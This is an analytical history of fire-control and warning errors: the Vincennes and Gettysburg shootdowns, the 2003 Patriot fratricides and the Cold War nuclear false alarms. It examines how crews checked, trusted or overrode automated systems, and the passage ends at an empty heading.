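Because the testimony and the tapes differed so much, Fogarty asked for a Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist to examine how the crew had perceived the data. They suggested "scenario fulfilment", in which a person becomes convinced that a particular event is under way, then unconsciously misreads or discards whatever does not fit. The coordinator believed he was watching an F-14 attack. The aircraft was heading for the ship and had ignored repeated warnings, and an attacking aircraft would be expected to descend. In the investigators' words, he made "an unconscious attempt to make available evidence fit a preconceived scenario".

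The diagnosis is plausible but unproven. The two specialists arrived after the hearings had ended, and nobody can test the diagnosis by repeating those seven minutes with a crew that expects an airliner. Three other crew members supported the coordinator's account, but Crowe noted that they may not have reached it independently. A simple mix-up of range and altitude would also explain the first false report. Both explanations could be true, since expecting an attack would explain why nobody noticed the mix-up for so long.

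Scenario fulfilment explains less about why the officers above him passed the report on. The air defence officer had the correct altitude on the console in front of him. He told investigators that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people" whom he knew to be reliable. He had served on the ship for five years, and Rogers had moved him to the seat beside his own because he was the best air defence officer aboard. An inexperienced officer took over as air warfare coordinator, which in Crist's view removed a second check on the reports. The tactical information coordinator was shouting towards the end, and Fogarty thought he had seen the new man as weak and taken the lead himself.

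Crist thought that the report of a descent might have been pivotal. Crowe disagreed, arguing that an aircraft at 13,000 feet and nine miles could still attack, and that the crew would have kept treating it as hostile even if nobody had called it an F-14. If he was right, the label that an operator applied in the first minute mattered more than the later F-14 identification or the report of a descent. The airliner could have done little to remove that label except answer the warnings or turn away. Fogarty thought that the airliner's pilot was probably not listening to the emergency frequency because he was busy with the climb and two sets of controllers. He also found that the warnings did not make clear which aircraft they were meant for.

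But Fogarty also called altitude one of the most useful signs that an aircraft has no hostile intent, and Rogers had already held his fire once when evidence was missing. Knowing that the aircraft was climbing steadily would have given him a second reason to wait. So Crist's view seems stronger, though this knowledge might only have delayed the decision.

### Did Aegis recognise an airliner?

Writers on military AI have drawn opposite lessons from the *Vincennes*. *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites it as an example of the harm algorithm aversion can do, saying that Aegis correctly identified a civilian airliner and the crew rejected the result. According to an article from the Stanley Center, Aegis misidentified the plane as a fighter and the crew trusted the system too much.

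The record supports neither version. Crowe wrote that Aegis "was never advertised as being capable of identifying the type of aircraft" and that identification remained a matter for human judgment. Aegis radar operators could not tell a large aircraft from a small one. The system tracked the plane's position, height and speed correctly, and people supplied both the "assumed enemy" and the F-14 labels.

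Each version is partly true. Fogarty concluded that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the data in the Aegis command system, which is the closest the record comes to what Kahn and colleagues describe. But the data, though consistent with an airliner, did not prove that the aircraft was one, because a fighter can also climb and reply in Mode III. The air defence officer also never looked at the altitude reading, so he could not have distrusted it. The Stanley Center is right that the equipment misled someone, since the false Mode II reply did appear on a console, and the supervisor attached it to the wrong aircraft.

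The display made both errors harder to catch. The large screens could not show altitude in real time, so an officer had to look down at his own console to see it. *Machine Failing* (2024) uses the shooting as evidence that flaws in how the armed forces buy systems and develop software contribute to accidents. The fixed range setting on the supervisor's console fits that argument well.

### The research that followed

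In August 1988 Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci announced changes to the displays and psychological testing for Aegis operators, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*. Fogarty had recommended studying stress in Aegis crews. Crist wanted the Navy to go further and measure human performance in its battle simulations, to see how overload affected the players.

The Navy's main research programme on the problem became Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS). It treated the *Vincennes* incident as a problem of training and display design as well as of how individuals handled stress. One of its methods was stress exposure training, in which trainees first learn what stress does to attention and memory, then practise skills for coping with it, and finally use those skills in realistic scenarios while trainers gradually add noise, workload and time pressure.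 The order matters because someone overwhelmed in the first exercise may learn little from it.

Another method was team self-correction, in which crew members review their own performance after an exercise, guided by a leader, instead of waiting for an instructor's verdict. They ask who had a piece of information, whether it reached the person who needed it, and whether anyone helped an overloaded colleague. A crew that had reviewed its exercises this way might have noticed that its air defence officer passed on altitudes without checking them.

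TADMUS researchers also designed displays that showed a track's altitude over time and listed the evidence for and against each possible identity. An altitude history would have helped with the error on the *Vincennes*, because a rising line is hard to mistake for a falling one. A list of evidence against the F-14 label would have kept in view the missing radar signals and the officer's remark about a commercial aircraft.

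Simulator tests can show whether such methods help crews in the simulator, but it is much harder to tell whether the gains last at sea. Crews rarely have to decide within minutes whether to fire at an ambiguous aircraft, and when they correctly hold their fire, there is usually no investigation to record why.

### The *Gettysburg* and the missing friendly signal

In December 2024 the cruiser *Gettysburg* commanded air defence for the aircraft carrier *Harry S. Truman* and its escorts. The carrier had just launched its first strikes of the deployment on the Houthis in Yemen, who answered with drones and anti-ship missiles sooner than the cruiser's crew had expected. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), which follows the Navy's investigation, reports that the cruiser then fired missiles at two F/A-18 Super Hornets, the first at 23:25 GMT on 21 December and the second about a minute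 later. The first missile hit its target, and the second passed one or two plane-lengths behind the other jet. The crew also targeted a third Super Hornet but did not fire at it.

The crew had mistaken the first jet for a Houthi cruise missile. Some of those on watch believed that all friendly aircraft had already landed. The crew of the *Vincennes* had also been misled by a false expectation, but on the *Gettysburg* the equipment was failing too. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* quotes investigators on repeated faults in the ship's IFF and in Link 16, the data network that American ships and aircraft use to share their positions. Link 16 had been down for about three hours that evening. The cruiser had also restricted its radar while its helicopter landed, and the restriction ended shortly before the shooting. A radar aircraft overhead was having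 problems as well.

Several crew members told investigators that the identification friend or foe (IFF) system failed often, but the people on watch that night did not know it was failing then. This mattered because a missing friendly reply is a reason to suspect an aircraft when the IFF is working, but almost no evidence about the aircraft when it is broken. The investigators described "expectation and false belief" that both systems were working properly.

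According to TWZ, Navy officials told reporters that the IFF problem affected other warships too, and that the Navy had spent more than $55 million since the shooting on correcting deficiencies in Aegis. A crew could not have repaired the software during the battle, but someone could have told the people on watch that a missing IFF reply meant little.

### Five minutes without an order

Neither Air Force Times nor TWZ says how long the captain of the *Gettysburg* had to decide. The most precise timings are for the events after the first launch. At 23:25 the strike group's lawyer saw friendly symbols on a track that the crew had identified as a cruise missile. Then a voice on the radio said, "Stop shooting at us." For almost five minutes the battle watch captain, a duty officer with the authority to call off an attack, gave no order to hold or cease fire.

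An order within seconds might have stopped the second missile. People had heard the warning, and word of a possible mistake was spreading, but nobody gave the order. Five minutes is longer than Rogers had between learning of the threat and firing, so more time alone would not have solved this problem.

The investigators judged the captain, Justin Hodges, more harshly than Fogarty had judged Rogers. They called the decision to fire "neither responsible nor prudent" and concluded that Hodges could have understood and addressed the faulty equipment and the crew's weak proficiency. They also wrote that action at several levels could have prevented the shooting. The Navy relieved Hodges in January 2025. The investigation was released on 4 December 2025, according to Janes. The published version leaves out many of its conclusions, including the disciplinary action, so outsiders cannot judge how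 the Navy divided the blame.

### What the crews had rehearsed

The *Gettysburg* and the rest of its strike group had practised little together. The cruiser operated with the group on only seven of the 45 days before the shooting, according to TWZ. Its crew did not help plan that day's attack on Yemen. When commanders switched some of the strike aircraft to defending the ships, Hodges was surprised enough to raise his concern with his superiors. One strike group official told investigators that the group's joint training at sea should have lasted longer than two days. He said they never got the chance to find out that something did not work and try something else, according to Air Force Times.

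The Gettysburg incident is a clear case for more rehearsal. It would have given the cruiser's crew a better chance of knowing which jets were still in the air, and the strike group could have found out whether a pilot's call to stop firing reached someone who would act on it.

The *Vincennes* is a harder case because its crew had trained a good deal. They had practised against missile attacks, fast patrol boats and aircraft on terrorist missions, and had run three exercises on the rules for opening fire. They had tried out their new seating plan on the way to the Gulf and in two periods of exercises in May. The ship left early and missed two further exercises, but Fogarty still found it adequately trained. The air defence officer trusted the men reporting to him because he had operated with them before, and this trust contributed to the mistake.

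Rehearsal can also teach a crew what to expect. Most of the exercises on Fogarty's list simulated attacks. In one, off the Philippines in May, the crew had to tell attacking aircraft from the ordinary traffic around an air base. Fogarty evidently thought the Navy needed much more practice at this. He recommended that some drones in live missile exercises fly like airliners, with the proper transponder codes and close to simulated enemies, and that aircraft playing the enemy sometimes pose as airliners.

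A hypothetical example shows why the mix of aircraft in exercises matters. Suppose nine out of ten unidentified aircraft in a crew's exercises are attackers, and attackers are twice as likely as airliners to ignore a radio warning. When an aircraft ignores a warning, a crew relying on that experience would estimate the chance of an attack at about 95 per cent (odds of 9 to 1, doubled to 18 to 1). If only one unidentified aircraft in 50 is an attacker in real operations, the true chance is about 4 per cent. The crew interprets the ignored warning correctly but overestimates the chance of an attack because attackers were much more common in its exercises.

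There is no direct evidence that exercises led anyone on the *Vincennes* to expect an F-14. Fogarty traced the crew's expectations to intelligence warnings, the attack on the *Stark* and the battle under way. But a crew that already has such reasons to expect an attack needs exercises that counter that expectation. These should include harmless aircraft that are late, silent and flying straight at the ship, in roughly the proportion the crew will encounter. For a ship like the *Gettysburg*, they should also include an unannounced IFF failure, which is a simple form of planted error.

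Crews can also rehearse checking reports. Crowe accepted that nobody in a battle can verify every report, but he wanted an air defence officer to confirm the important ones, especially those that change the assessment of the situation just as the captain is about to fire. On the *Vincennes*, that would have meant reading one number from a console, with 20 to 30 seconds to do it.

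## Patriot missile batteries in Iraq, 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Army crews operating the Patriot air and missile defence system shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado on 22 March and a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April, killing three airmen. On the *Vincennes* and the *Gettysburg*, the captain had decided to fire. A Patriot battery also has a mode in which its computer launches missiles unless a soldier stops it, which leaves the crew on the loop.

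### How a battery engages a target

A typical battery has a radar, several launchers and a control station. According to teaching slides from MIT OpenCourseWare (2004), the two main crew roles are the tactical control officer, who identifies tracks and decides whether to engage them, and an assistant, who helps with the tracks and fires the missile.

John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, began working on Patriot in the late 1970s. His *Patriot Wars* (2017) breaks an engagement into four steps. First, the radar detects an object and the computer classifies it, for example as an aircraft, a ballistic missile or an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar signals. The computer bases the classification on the object's flight profile and other features, including whether it replies to an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal. Second, the operators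 add what they know from other sources and apply the rules of engagement. The third step is the decision to fire. Fourth, the missile flies toward its target, and the operators can still abort it.

The two modes differ at the third step. In semi-automatic mode, the battery cannot fire until an operator authorises the engagement. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator halts it, an arrangement the US directive now calls operator-supervised. Hawley does not say how many seconds an operator has to halt a launch or abort a missile. The time would depend on the target's speed and distance. The clearest figure from Iraq is about one minute, a British estimate of how long the crew that shot down the Tornado had to decide.

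Engineers adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, an American system of the early 1970s designed to intercept nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where there is much more traffic and the computer is more likely to misjudge a track. Hawley calls Patriot's algorithms "brittle", meaning they cannot reliably handle unusual or ambiguous cases. He also describes the automatic mode as mostly all-or-nothing, giving operators few points at which to influence the computer's choices.

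When the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use the automatic mode. In the 1991 Gulf War, crews used it against Iraqi Scud missiles because a person can't direct all the steps of engaging a ballistic missile in the time available. Hawley thinks the Army came out of the war far too confident in the automatic mode.

### The Tornado

The Tornado was the second of a pair returning from Iraq to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. It had just begun its descent, at a little under 18,000 feet, when the missile hit it, killing both crew members. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of an RAF board of inquiry, which exchanged evidence with US Army investigators.

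The Patriot crew were watching for ballistic missiles when their display showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. They sent the track an IFF query, received no reply and fired in self-defence. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US defence secretary, Patriot crews had no assigned air defence role in the war but were allowed to defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles. The crew were therefore allowed to fire because of the computer's label, and would not have been allowed to fire at an ordinary aircraft.

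The label was wrong because the computer's criteria were very broad. Programmers had based them on the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, and a Tornado descending to land matched them. The RAF board thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the known threat from Iraq.

The board concluded that the Tornado's IFF had a fault. Ground crew had tested its encrypted mode, Mode 4, before the engines started, and the navigator checked the switches in flight. But the board found no firm evidence that the IFF had answered any interrogation during the mission. The most likely cause was a power failure that triggered no warning in the cockpit. The air force had a procedure for aircraft with a failed IFF, but the crew had no reason to use it because they did not know that theirs had failed.

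The battery's IFF equipment worked in Mode 4, but nobody had loaded the codes for Mode 1, the unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft used in Iraq. The board counted this as a contributory factor, although the codes could have saved the Tornado only if the aircraft's own IFF fault had left Mode 1 working.

The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew could reach their battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery, which may be why they lacked the Mode 1 codes. This limited contact also kept them from seeing the wider air picture. The board thought a better picture would have made them more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft whose IFF was broken.

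FlightGlobal reports that the crew were monitoring up to 50 tracks. The Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. They had practised recognising generic threats but had little practice identifying false alarms. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But waiting would have seemed reckless to a crew who believed a missile was about to hit them.

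The battery may not have been in automatic mode. The Ministry of Defence writes that the crew launched the missile, which suggests a deliberate decision, whereas Hawley attributes both shootdowns to the Army's reliance on the automatic mode. If the crew did authorise the shot, human approval made no difference, because the officer had only his own doubts to set against the computer's label, and his training had discouraged them.

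US Central Command blamed the failed transponder. It found that the crew had followed the rules of engagement and had not been negligent, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The RAF board agreed that the crew had complied with the rules, but it listed the rules among eight contributory factors. Another was the return route, which planners had drawn up without considering where the Patriot batteries were. The British explanation is better because some transponders are bound to fail in an air campaign of that size, and the other safeguards should stop a battery from firing when one does.

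### The F/A-18

After the Tornado was lost, commanders wanted a second check before any launch. Some units left their computers in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so no missile could be launched until someone returned a launcher to ready.

On 2 April, Lieutenant Nathan White was flying one of two F/A-18s back to the carrier *Kitty Hawk*. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), which draws on a summary released by Central Command, reports that operators at one battery mistook his jet for an Iraqi missile and notified their command centre, which also marked the track as a missile. Seconds later, a second battery closer to the front reported a missile heading towards it. The matching reports made everyone more confident, and the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles.

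Hawley gives a different account of that order, in which the tactical director at the command centre told the batteries to bring their launchers to ready but only meant them to prepare. The batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, which the director either did not know or forgot under pressure. The first available launcher therefore fired at once. The two accounts are compatible if the launch order in Central Command's summary was the order to get ready, in which case nobody decided to shoot.

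Hawley also writes that the ballistic missile track was false and that investigators later attributed it to electromagnetic interference with the radar. The interceptor, which had its own seeker for the final approach, searched for the nonexistent missile and found White's jet instead. This would explain how operators could have mistaken an aircraft for something much faster, a question Central Command's summary left open. The Washington Post does not mention the jet's IFF. A working one might not have helped, since no aircraft was at the false track's position to reply.

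Other Patriot crews had seen false missiles. The AI Incident Database carries an account by Robert Riggs, a CBS reporter who was in a Patriot command post when a technician from Raytheon, the main contractor, ran in shouting "Don't shoot!" Postol suggests in *An Informed Guess About Why Patriot Fired Upon Friendly Aircraft* that two similar radars tracking the same target in the same mode could create a ghost missile on the screen. The operators treated the second battery's report as independent confirmation of the first, but if his guess is right, it should have added very little, because both reports could have come from the same fault.

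An Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because it found there had been enough evidence to abort the engagement after launch. Central Command took no disciplinary action. Hawley thought a reprimand was unwarranted and attributed the recommendation to hindsight bias. To abort in time, the director would have had to realize, while the missile was in the air, that an order to prepare had led to a launch, and then that the target was false.

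### Why the supervisors did not step in

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who headed the Army's air defence branch, asked how crews could stay vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley investigated with colleagues at the Army Research Laboratory and concluded that people are very bad at this kind of job. Watching a screen where nothing unusual happens is tiring, and attention fades. When a system has worked well for a long time, operators stop making checks they would otherwise make. They also lose their sense of the wider situation because they are no longer handling it themselves, so they notice problems late and take longer to regain control. Since emergencies are rare, operators get little practice at the cases where they are most needed.

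Misplaced trust explains the two shootdowns better than fading attention does. The crews noticed the tracks promptly, and the crew that fired on the Tornado checked for an IFF reply. But they had no reason to doubt the computer's label and lacked the knowledge to test it.

Hawley blames the crews' training for much of this. The Army's board of inquiry criticised it for emphasising "rote drills" over critical thinking and problem solving. Crews practised set procedures, and the Army treated correct performance as proof that they were ready for duty. Such drills can help a crew engage a hostile track faster, but they do not teach the crew to ask whether the track is hostile. After 1991 the Army had also reduced its crews' experience level and amount of training.

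In *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011), Hawley contrasts drill with expertise, by which he means the ability to think critically about a developing situation using extensive technical and tactical knowledge. People acquire expertise through difficult cases and coaching from experts, and research suggests that even competence takes several years of full-time work. The Army's personnel system moved soldiers to other jobs before then.

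Poor design made the crews' job harder. In *Machine Failing*, Hawley recalls an early Patriot interface so sensitive that an insect landing on it could change the settings. The Army fielded it anyway, partly because the development process didn't allow for going back to change it. Systems like Patriot had also long been required to have "positive human control", but nobody had clearly defined the term. Hawley says officials considered the requirement met even when there was little more than "a warm body" at the console.

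He had warned the Army about over-reliance on the automatic mode in an unpublished paper in 1992. That may have made him too ready to see his warning confirmed, but the Defense Science Board reached similar conclusions about the system as a whole. It found that Mode 4 IFF had performed very poorly, as it already had in many exercises. It also found that Patriot, Aegis and airborne radar aircraft shared information much less well than people assumed, so a battery could be "very much alone".

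The Defense Science Board's third criticism was that the largely automatic procedures suited a heavy missile attack, which Iraq never mounted. In 30 days, Patriot crews engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. If the computer had mistaken one sortie in 4,500 for a missile, it would have reported about as many false missiles as real ones. An operator who knew these figures would have had good reason to question a missile label that no other evidence supported.

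### What changed, and whether it worked

The most direct change was a new setting called Weapon Safe, which prevents the battery from engaging a track until an operator explicitly consents. It lets crews check a track again before firing, which they had tried to do by putting launchers on standby. Because the operator consents to a specific track, a general order to get ready should no longer cause a launch.

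Other changes aimed to give crews better information. In December 2004 the U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* described new satellite radio links for battalion command posts and better software for identifying and matching tracks. The head of RAF Strike Command recommended an IFF check after every take-off and a cockpit warning for every type of IFF failure. FlightGlobal reported that the RAF would fit new IFF equipment to all its Tornado GR4s.

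The Army also added incidents like those of 2003 to its training and taught crews how to query the system's classifications. But Hawley wrote in 2017 that courses had not become much longer and that soldiers still did not stay in the job long enough to become truly proficient. His team and the Air Defense School had demonstrated training based on deliberate practice (repeated, coached work on difficult tasks) with soldiers from an operational unit. In the Armed Forces Journal he called the results positive but gave no scores. Units could then obtain the extra training equipment, but the Army did little to change how it taught, though he considered that the more important reform.

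There is little public evidence that the changes reduced the risk. The U.S. Army claimed that the changes had already improved Patriot's performance, but published no test results with the claim. After White's death, the Air Force took away the batteries' authority to engage, even in self-defence, and no Patriot fired again in that campaign. The absence of a third shootdown therefore does not show that the changes worked.

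In 2011 Hawley quoted J. Michael Gilmore, the Pentagon's director of operational testing, as saying that Patriot now required more expertise than the Army's training standard provided. In 2017 Hawley wrote that incidents like those of 2003 still occurred in tests of new software, particularly when events did not follow the script. He gave no rates, so it is unclear whether such incidents had become less common, but they show that crews could still make mistakes in situations they had not rehearsed.

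### When a human check costs lives

Requiring consent for every launch also has risks. In the last days of the 1991 Gulf War, a Scud hit a barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 American soldiers after a Patriot battery failed to intercept it. *Machine Failing* attributes the failure to a timing error in the software, so a faster operator would not have prevented it. But that one missed missile killed more than nine times as many people as the two shootdowns in 2003. Defenders of the automatic mode can also cite the Defense Science Board's judgment that eight of the nine ballistic missile engagements in 2003 were successful and the ninth probably was. None of the missiles harmed coalition forces.

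Despite his criticisms, Hawley accepts that crews need a high level of automation when many ballistic missiles arrive at once. Operators who trust the system too little in such an attack could be overwhelmed. If 12 missiles arrived over two minutes and the officer needed 20 seconds to check each one, he could check only six in time. Under a rule requiring his consent, the crew could not fire at the other six.

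This argument for automatic fire is strong against a salvo but weaker for Iraq in 2003, where the nine ballistic missiles came over a month. Even a single missile, though, may leave no time to consult a distant headquarters. Hawley makes this point about the Air Force's decision to itself authorise every Patriot shot, which he says effectively took the batteries out of action. Luckily, Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles at them.

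### Limits set in advance

Commanders can decide beforehand, with hours or days to think, what a battery may engage automatically, where and for how long. This is a middle option between automatic fire at everything and consent for every shot, and it leaves the crew less to decide in the final minute. The US directive's limits on time and area are based on the same idea.

For the Tornado, the most useful limit would have been on the type of target. Officers planning the deployment could have asked which anti-radiation missiles Iraq had and narrowed the computer's criteria to match. A limit on area could also have helped. The Defense Science Board recommended safe corridors for returning aircraft, and planners could have routed the Tornado away from the batteries. A time limit might allow automatic fire only for ten minutes after a warning that the enemy had launched a ballistic missile, and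 require consent at all other times.

White's death would have been harder to prevent this way, because the computer reported a ballistic missile, the target for which automatic fire is easiest to justify. A safe corridor might have protected him if his route lay inside it and the battery could not fire into it. A rule that allowed automatic fire only when a different kind of sensor had also detected the launch might also have protected him, because two Patriot radars would not have counted as independent confirmation.

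Limits set in advance can still be poor. People had chosen the overly broad criteria for anti-radiation missiles beforehand, and nobody adapted them to Iraq before the batteries deployed. Putting the launchers on standby was another limit, and it failed because the tactical director did not realise what lifting it would do. Crews therefore need a display that clearly shows which limits are in force, and practice in lifting them. Planners also have to keep changing the corridors, because an enemy that learns where they are can send its own aircraft through them.

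## Nuclear false alarms, 1979 to 1995

The operators who shot down Nathan White's F/A-18 treated reports from two similar Patriot radars as independent confirmation. The American nuclear warning system guards against this mistake by using two different kinds of sensor, which should agree before officers treat a warning as real. Four false alarms between 1979 and 1995, two American, one Soviet and one Russian, show how officers checked a machine's warning when a missile's flight time set the deadline.

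### Two kinds of sensor

Senators Hart and Goldwater investigated the American warning system for the Armed Services Committee. Their report, *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980), explains that satellites first detect the heat of a burning rocket motor, and radars on the ground then track the missile itself. The two sensors respond to different physical phenomena, so the same thing will rarely cause a false alarm in both. Engineers call this "dual phenomenology". In October 1960, for example, a radar in Greenland picked up echoes from the moon and reported a missile attack. A heat-sensing satellite would have detected no rocket exhaust, but the United States had no such satellites yet.

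Officers can also check a warning against the order in which reports should arrive. Satellites should detect a launch first, then coastal radars should detect any missiles from submarines, and several minutes later northern radars should detect missiles from the Soviet Union. In June 1978, the only sensor to report an attack was a radar that normally detects missiles near the end of their flight. William Odom, military assistant to national security adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski, wrote to Brzezinski that this had made an attack very unlikely from the beginning. The officers traced the report to a computer mistake within seven minutes (Odom, 1978, *Daily Report Item*).

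The two-sensor rule guides the officers who assess a warning. It does not bind the president, who can order a launch on less.

### The three conferences

When a warning appears, duty officers at four command posts confer by telephone. In 1980 these were NORAD in Colorado, the Strategic Air Command (SAC) in Nebraska, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon, and its backup in Maryland. If the threat seems real, they bring in more senior people in two further steps. Hart and Goldwater counted the conferences from January 1979 to June 1980:

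| Conference | Who takes part | Purpose | Number held |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile Display | Duty officers | Decide whether the data show a threat | 3,703 routine, 147 on possible threats |
| Threat Assessment | Senior officers, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Assess the threat and start protecting forces | 4 |
| Missile Attack | All senior officials, including the president | Respond to a threat that persists | 0 |

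The officers therefore examined a possible threat to North America about twice a week. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) lists a fifth Threat Assessment Conference, on 6 June 1980, but the White House memo *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), written that day, supports the senators' count of four.

NORAD's commander has the most influence over whether a warning moves to a higher level, because he states how confident he is that an attack is under way. According to a February 1977 White House table published by the National Security Archive, an assessment of medium or high confidence immediately turned a Threat Assessment Conference into a Missile Attack Conference.

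This is deliberate fact-checking under a deadline. The officers have a narrow factual question, whether missiles are coming, and they know beforehand which sources to compare and who must give an answer. They can also take reversible steps, such as starting bomber engines, while they check.

Duty officers did not always follow the procedure. On 3 October 1979, one of three radars on the West Coast reported with high confidence that a submarine-launched missile would land 150 nautical miles off Oregon. The object was an old rocket body falling out of orbit. According to Odom's *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (1979), the Pentagon duty officer should technically have started a call that included Brzezinski and the defence secretary, but did not. In the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's “Chilling” Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022), Odom recalls wondering "how to use the remaining four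 or five minutes".

### November 1979: test data on the live display

On 9 November 1979, screens at the command posts showed a massive Soviet attack, which the National Security Archive puts at 1,400 missiles. Defense Secretary Harold Brown explained the incident to President Jimmy Carter in a memo that Odom forwarded in *NORAD False Alarm* (1979). The display showed more than 200 incoming submarine-launched missiles, but radars detected none and satellites showed no launches. Within 60 seconds, officers at SAC and the Pentagon noticed signs that did not fit a real attack. A Threat Assessment Conference judged the warning false in under six minutes. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* counts eight minutes from when the data appeared to when NORAD assessed that no attack was under way.

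Brown also noted that the satellites and radars were working normally. The fact that they had detected nothing was therefore real evidence against an attack, unlike the missing IFF reply on the *Gettysburg*.

NORAD launched ten fighters, and the president's emergency command aircraft took off without him. Kimball (2019) writes in *Nuclear False Warnings and the Risk of Catastrophe* that American bombers and missiles went on full alert, but Brown told Carter that nobody had activated any nuclear-armed aircraft or raised the alert level of the nuclear forces. Brown had a reason to be reassuring, but he wrote within two weeks of the alarm and had the military's own reports, so his account is probably more reliable.

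The cause is less certain than usually reported. UPI (2019) reports that a lieutenant colonel put a war-games tape into the wrong machine. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls the "wrong tape" version a distortion. NORAD was testing software with a simulated attack, and the simulation somehow reached the regular warning display. After four months of investigation, NORAD commander Hartinger (1980) wrote that his staff could not reproduce the exact failure. He did not know whether a person, a computer or both had caused it.

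### June 1980: a faulty chip

At about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, SAC's display showed two missiles launched from submarines. Eighteen seconds later it showed more. SAC called NORAD, which had no sign of any launch. The SAC duty controller still sent bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines, because his instructions required it on any indication of an attack. The display cleared, then showed missiles launched from the Soviet Union. Later, the Pentagon's display showed submarine-launched missiles.

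Hart and Goldwater give three reasons why the command posts dismissed the warning within minutes. The sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not develop as they would in a real attack, and different command posts were seeing different attacks. SAC and the Pentagon could check some of the sensor data themselves because the satellites and one type of coastal radar sent data to them directly, as well as through NORAD. The other radars reported only to NORAD, so the other posts had no separate feed from those radars to compare.

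Investigators blamed an integrated circuit that cost 46 cents. NORAD tested its lines by constantly sending messages in the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros in place of the number of missiles. The faulty circuit randomly replaced some of the zeros with 2s. NORAD staff could not see the error because they had no display of the outgoing messages.

This detail may also explain a story about Brzezinski. Robert Gates, later the defence secretary, wrote that Odom woke Brzezinski at 3 a.m. to report about 250 missiles, then called again to report 2,200. A minute before Brzezinski planned to telephone Carter, Odom called a third time to say that other warning systems showed no launches. The calls may well date from June 1980, although writers usually place them in November 1979. The June alarm came in the early hours in Washington, while the November alarm came in mid-morning. A circuit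 that wrote 2s over zeros could also have produced 2,200, although not 250.

NORAD changed the format of its test messages and added a display of outgoing data. SAC told its duty officer to compare NORAD's data with the direct sensor data, under most conditions, before alerting the bombers. The senators still defended the decision to start the engines, since bombers have only minutes to escape.

The confusion that followed worried the senators more. The Pacific Command's airborne command post took off after NORAD had confirmed there was no threat. The senators asked whether the same officers could have handled a real attack that began with a burst of false data. Staff who have just learned to distrust the display might take too long to believe a real warning.

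### September 1983: Stanislav Petrov

The American officers could compare two kinds of sensor, but Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel, had to give his assessment before the second kind could help him. On the night of 26 September 1983 he was on duty south of Moscow, at the command centre for the Soviet Union's new warning satellites, when the system reported one missile launched from the United States, then four more. After about five minutes Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm.

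Much of what people know about Petrov's reasoning comes from interviews he gave from the 1990s on. He told David Hoffman of the Washington Post in 1999 that he had "a funny feeling in my gut". He thought nobody would start a nuclear war with only five missiles, and he did not fully trust the new system. Ground radars showed no missiles, but this was weak evidence because they could not detect anything beyond the horizon and would not have picked up a real attack until some minutes later. Investigators later attributed the alarm to sunlight reflecting off high clouds.

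The core of the story is well supported. Yury Votintsev, the retired general who had commanded the Soviet missile defence forces, also described the alarm in the 1990s. Petrov's job was to assess the warning and report it, and others would have decided what to do. He had no launch button, although later retellings add that he refused to press one or disobeyed an order to fire. In 2006 Russia's mission to the United Nations said nobody could have launched missiles based on data from a single system, because a launch would have required confirmation from satellites, radars and intelligence.

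The mission had an interest in showing that Soviet procedures were safe. Nobody can know what Petrov's superiors would have done if he had reported a real attack. They might have waited for radar to confirm it, but they would have begun that wait believing an attack was probably under way, at a time of high tension with the United States. His report of a false alarm therefore mattered, even if it did not by itself prevent a war.

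### January 1995: a research rocket

On 25 January 1995 Norwegian and American scientists launched a large rocket from northern Norway to study the northern lights. A Russian radar crew detected it and thought it might be a missile from an American submarine. Such a missile could have reached Moscow in roughly ten minutes. The warning reached President Boris Yeltsin, who said the next day that he had activated his nuclear briefcase, the portable terminal for consulting his commanders and authorising a launch.

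Norway had told the Russian government about the launch weeks earlier, but the notice never reached the radar crew. The notice was the best independent source available, and a phone call to someone who had read it could have identified the rocket. Instead the Russians tracked the rocket for several minutes, until they could see that it was not heading for Russia. Their satellites were of limited use because they mainly watched missile fields in the United States, not the sea off Norway.

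It is unclear how dangerous the episode was. Activating the briefcase let Yeltsin take part in the assessment, much as an American Missile Attack Conference would include the president. There is no public evidence that anyone advised him to launch.

### Where the check could fail

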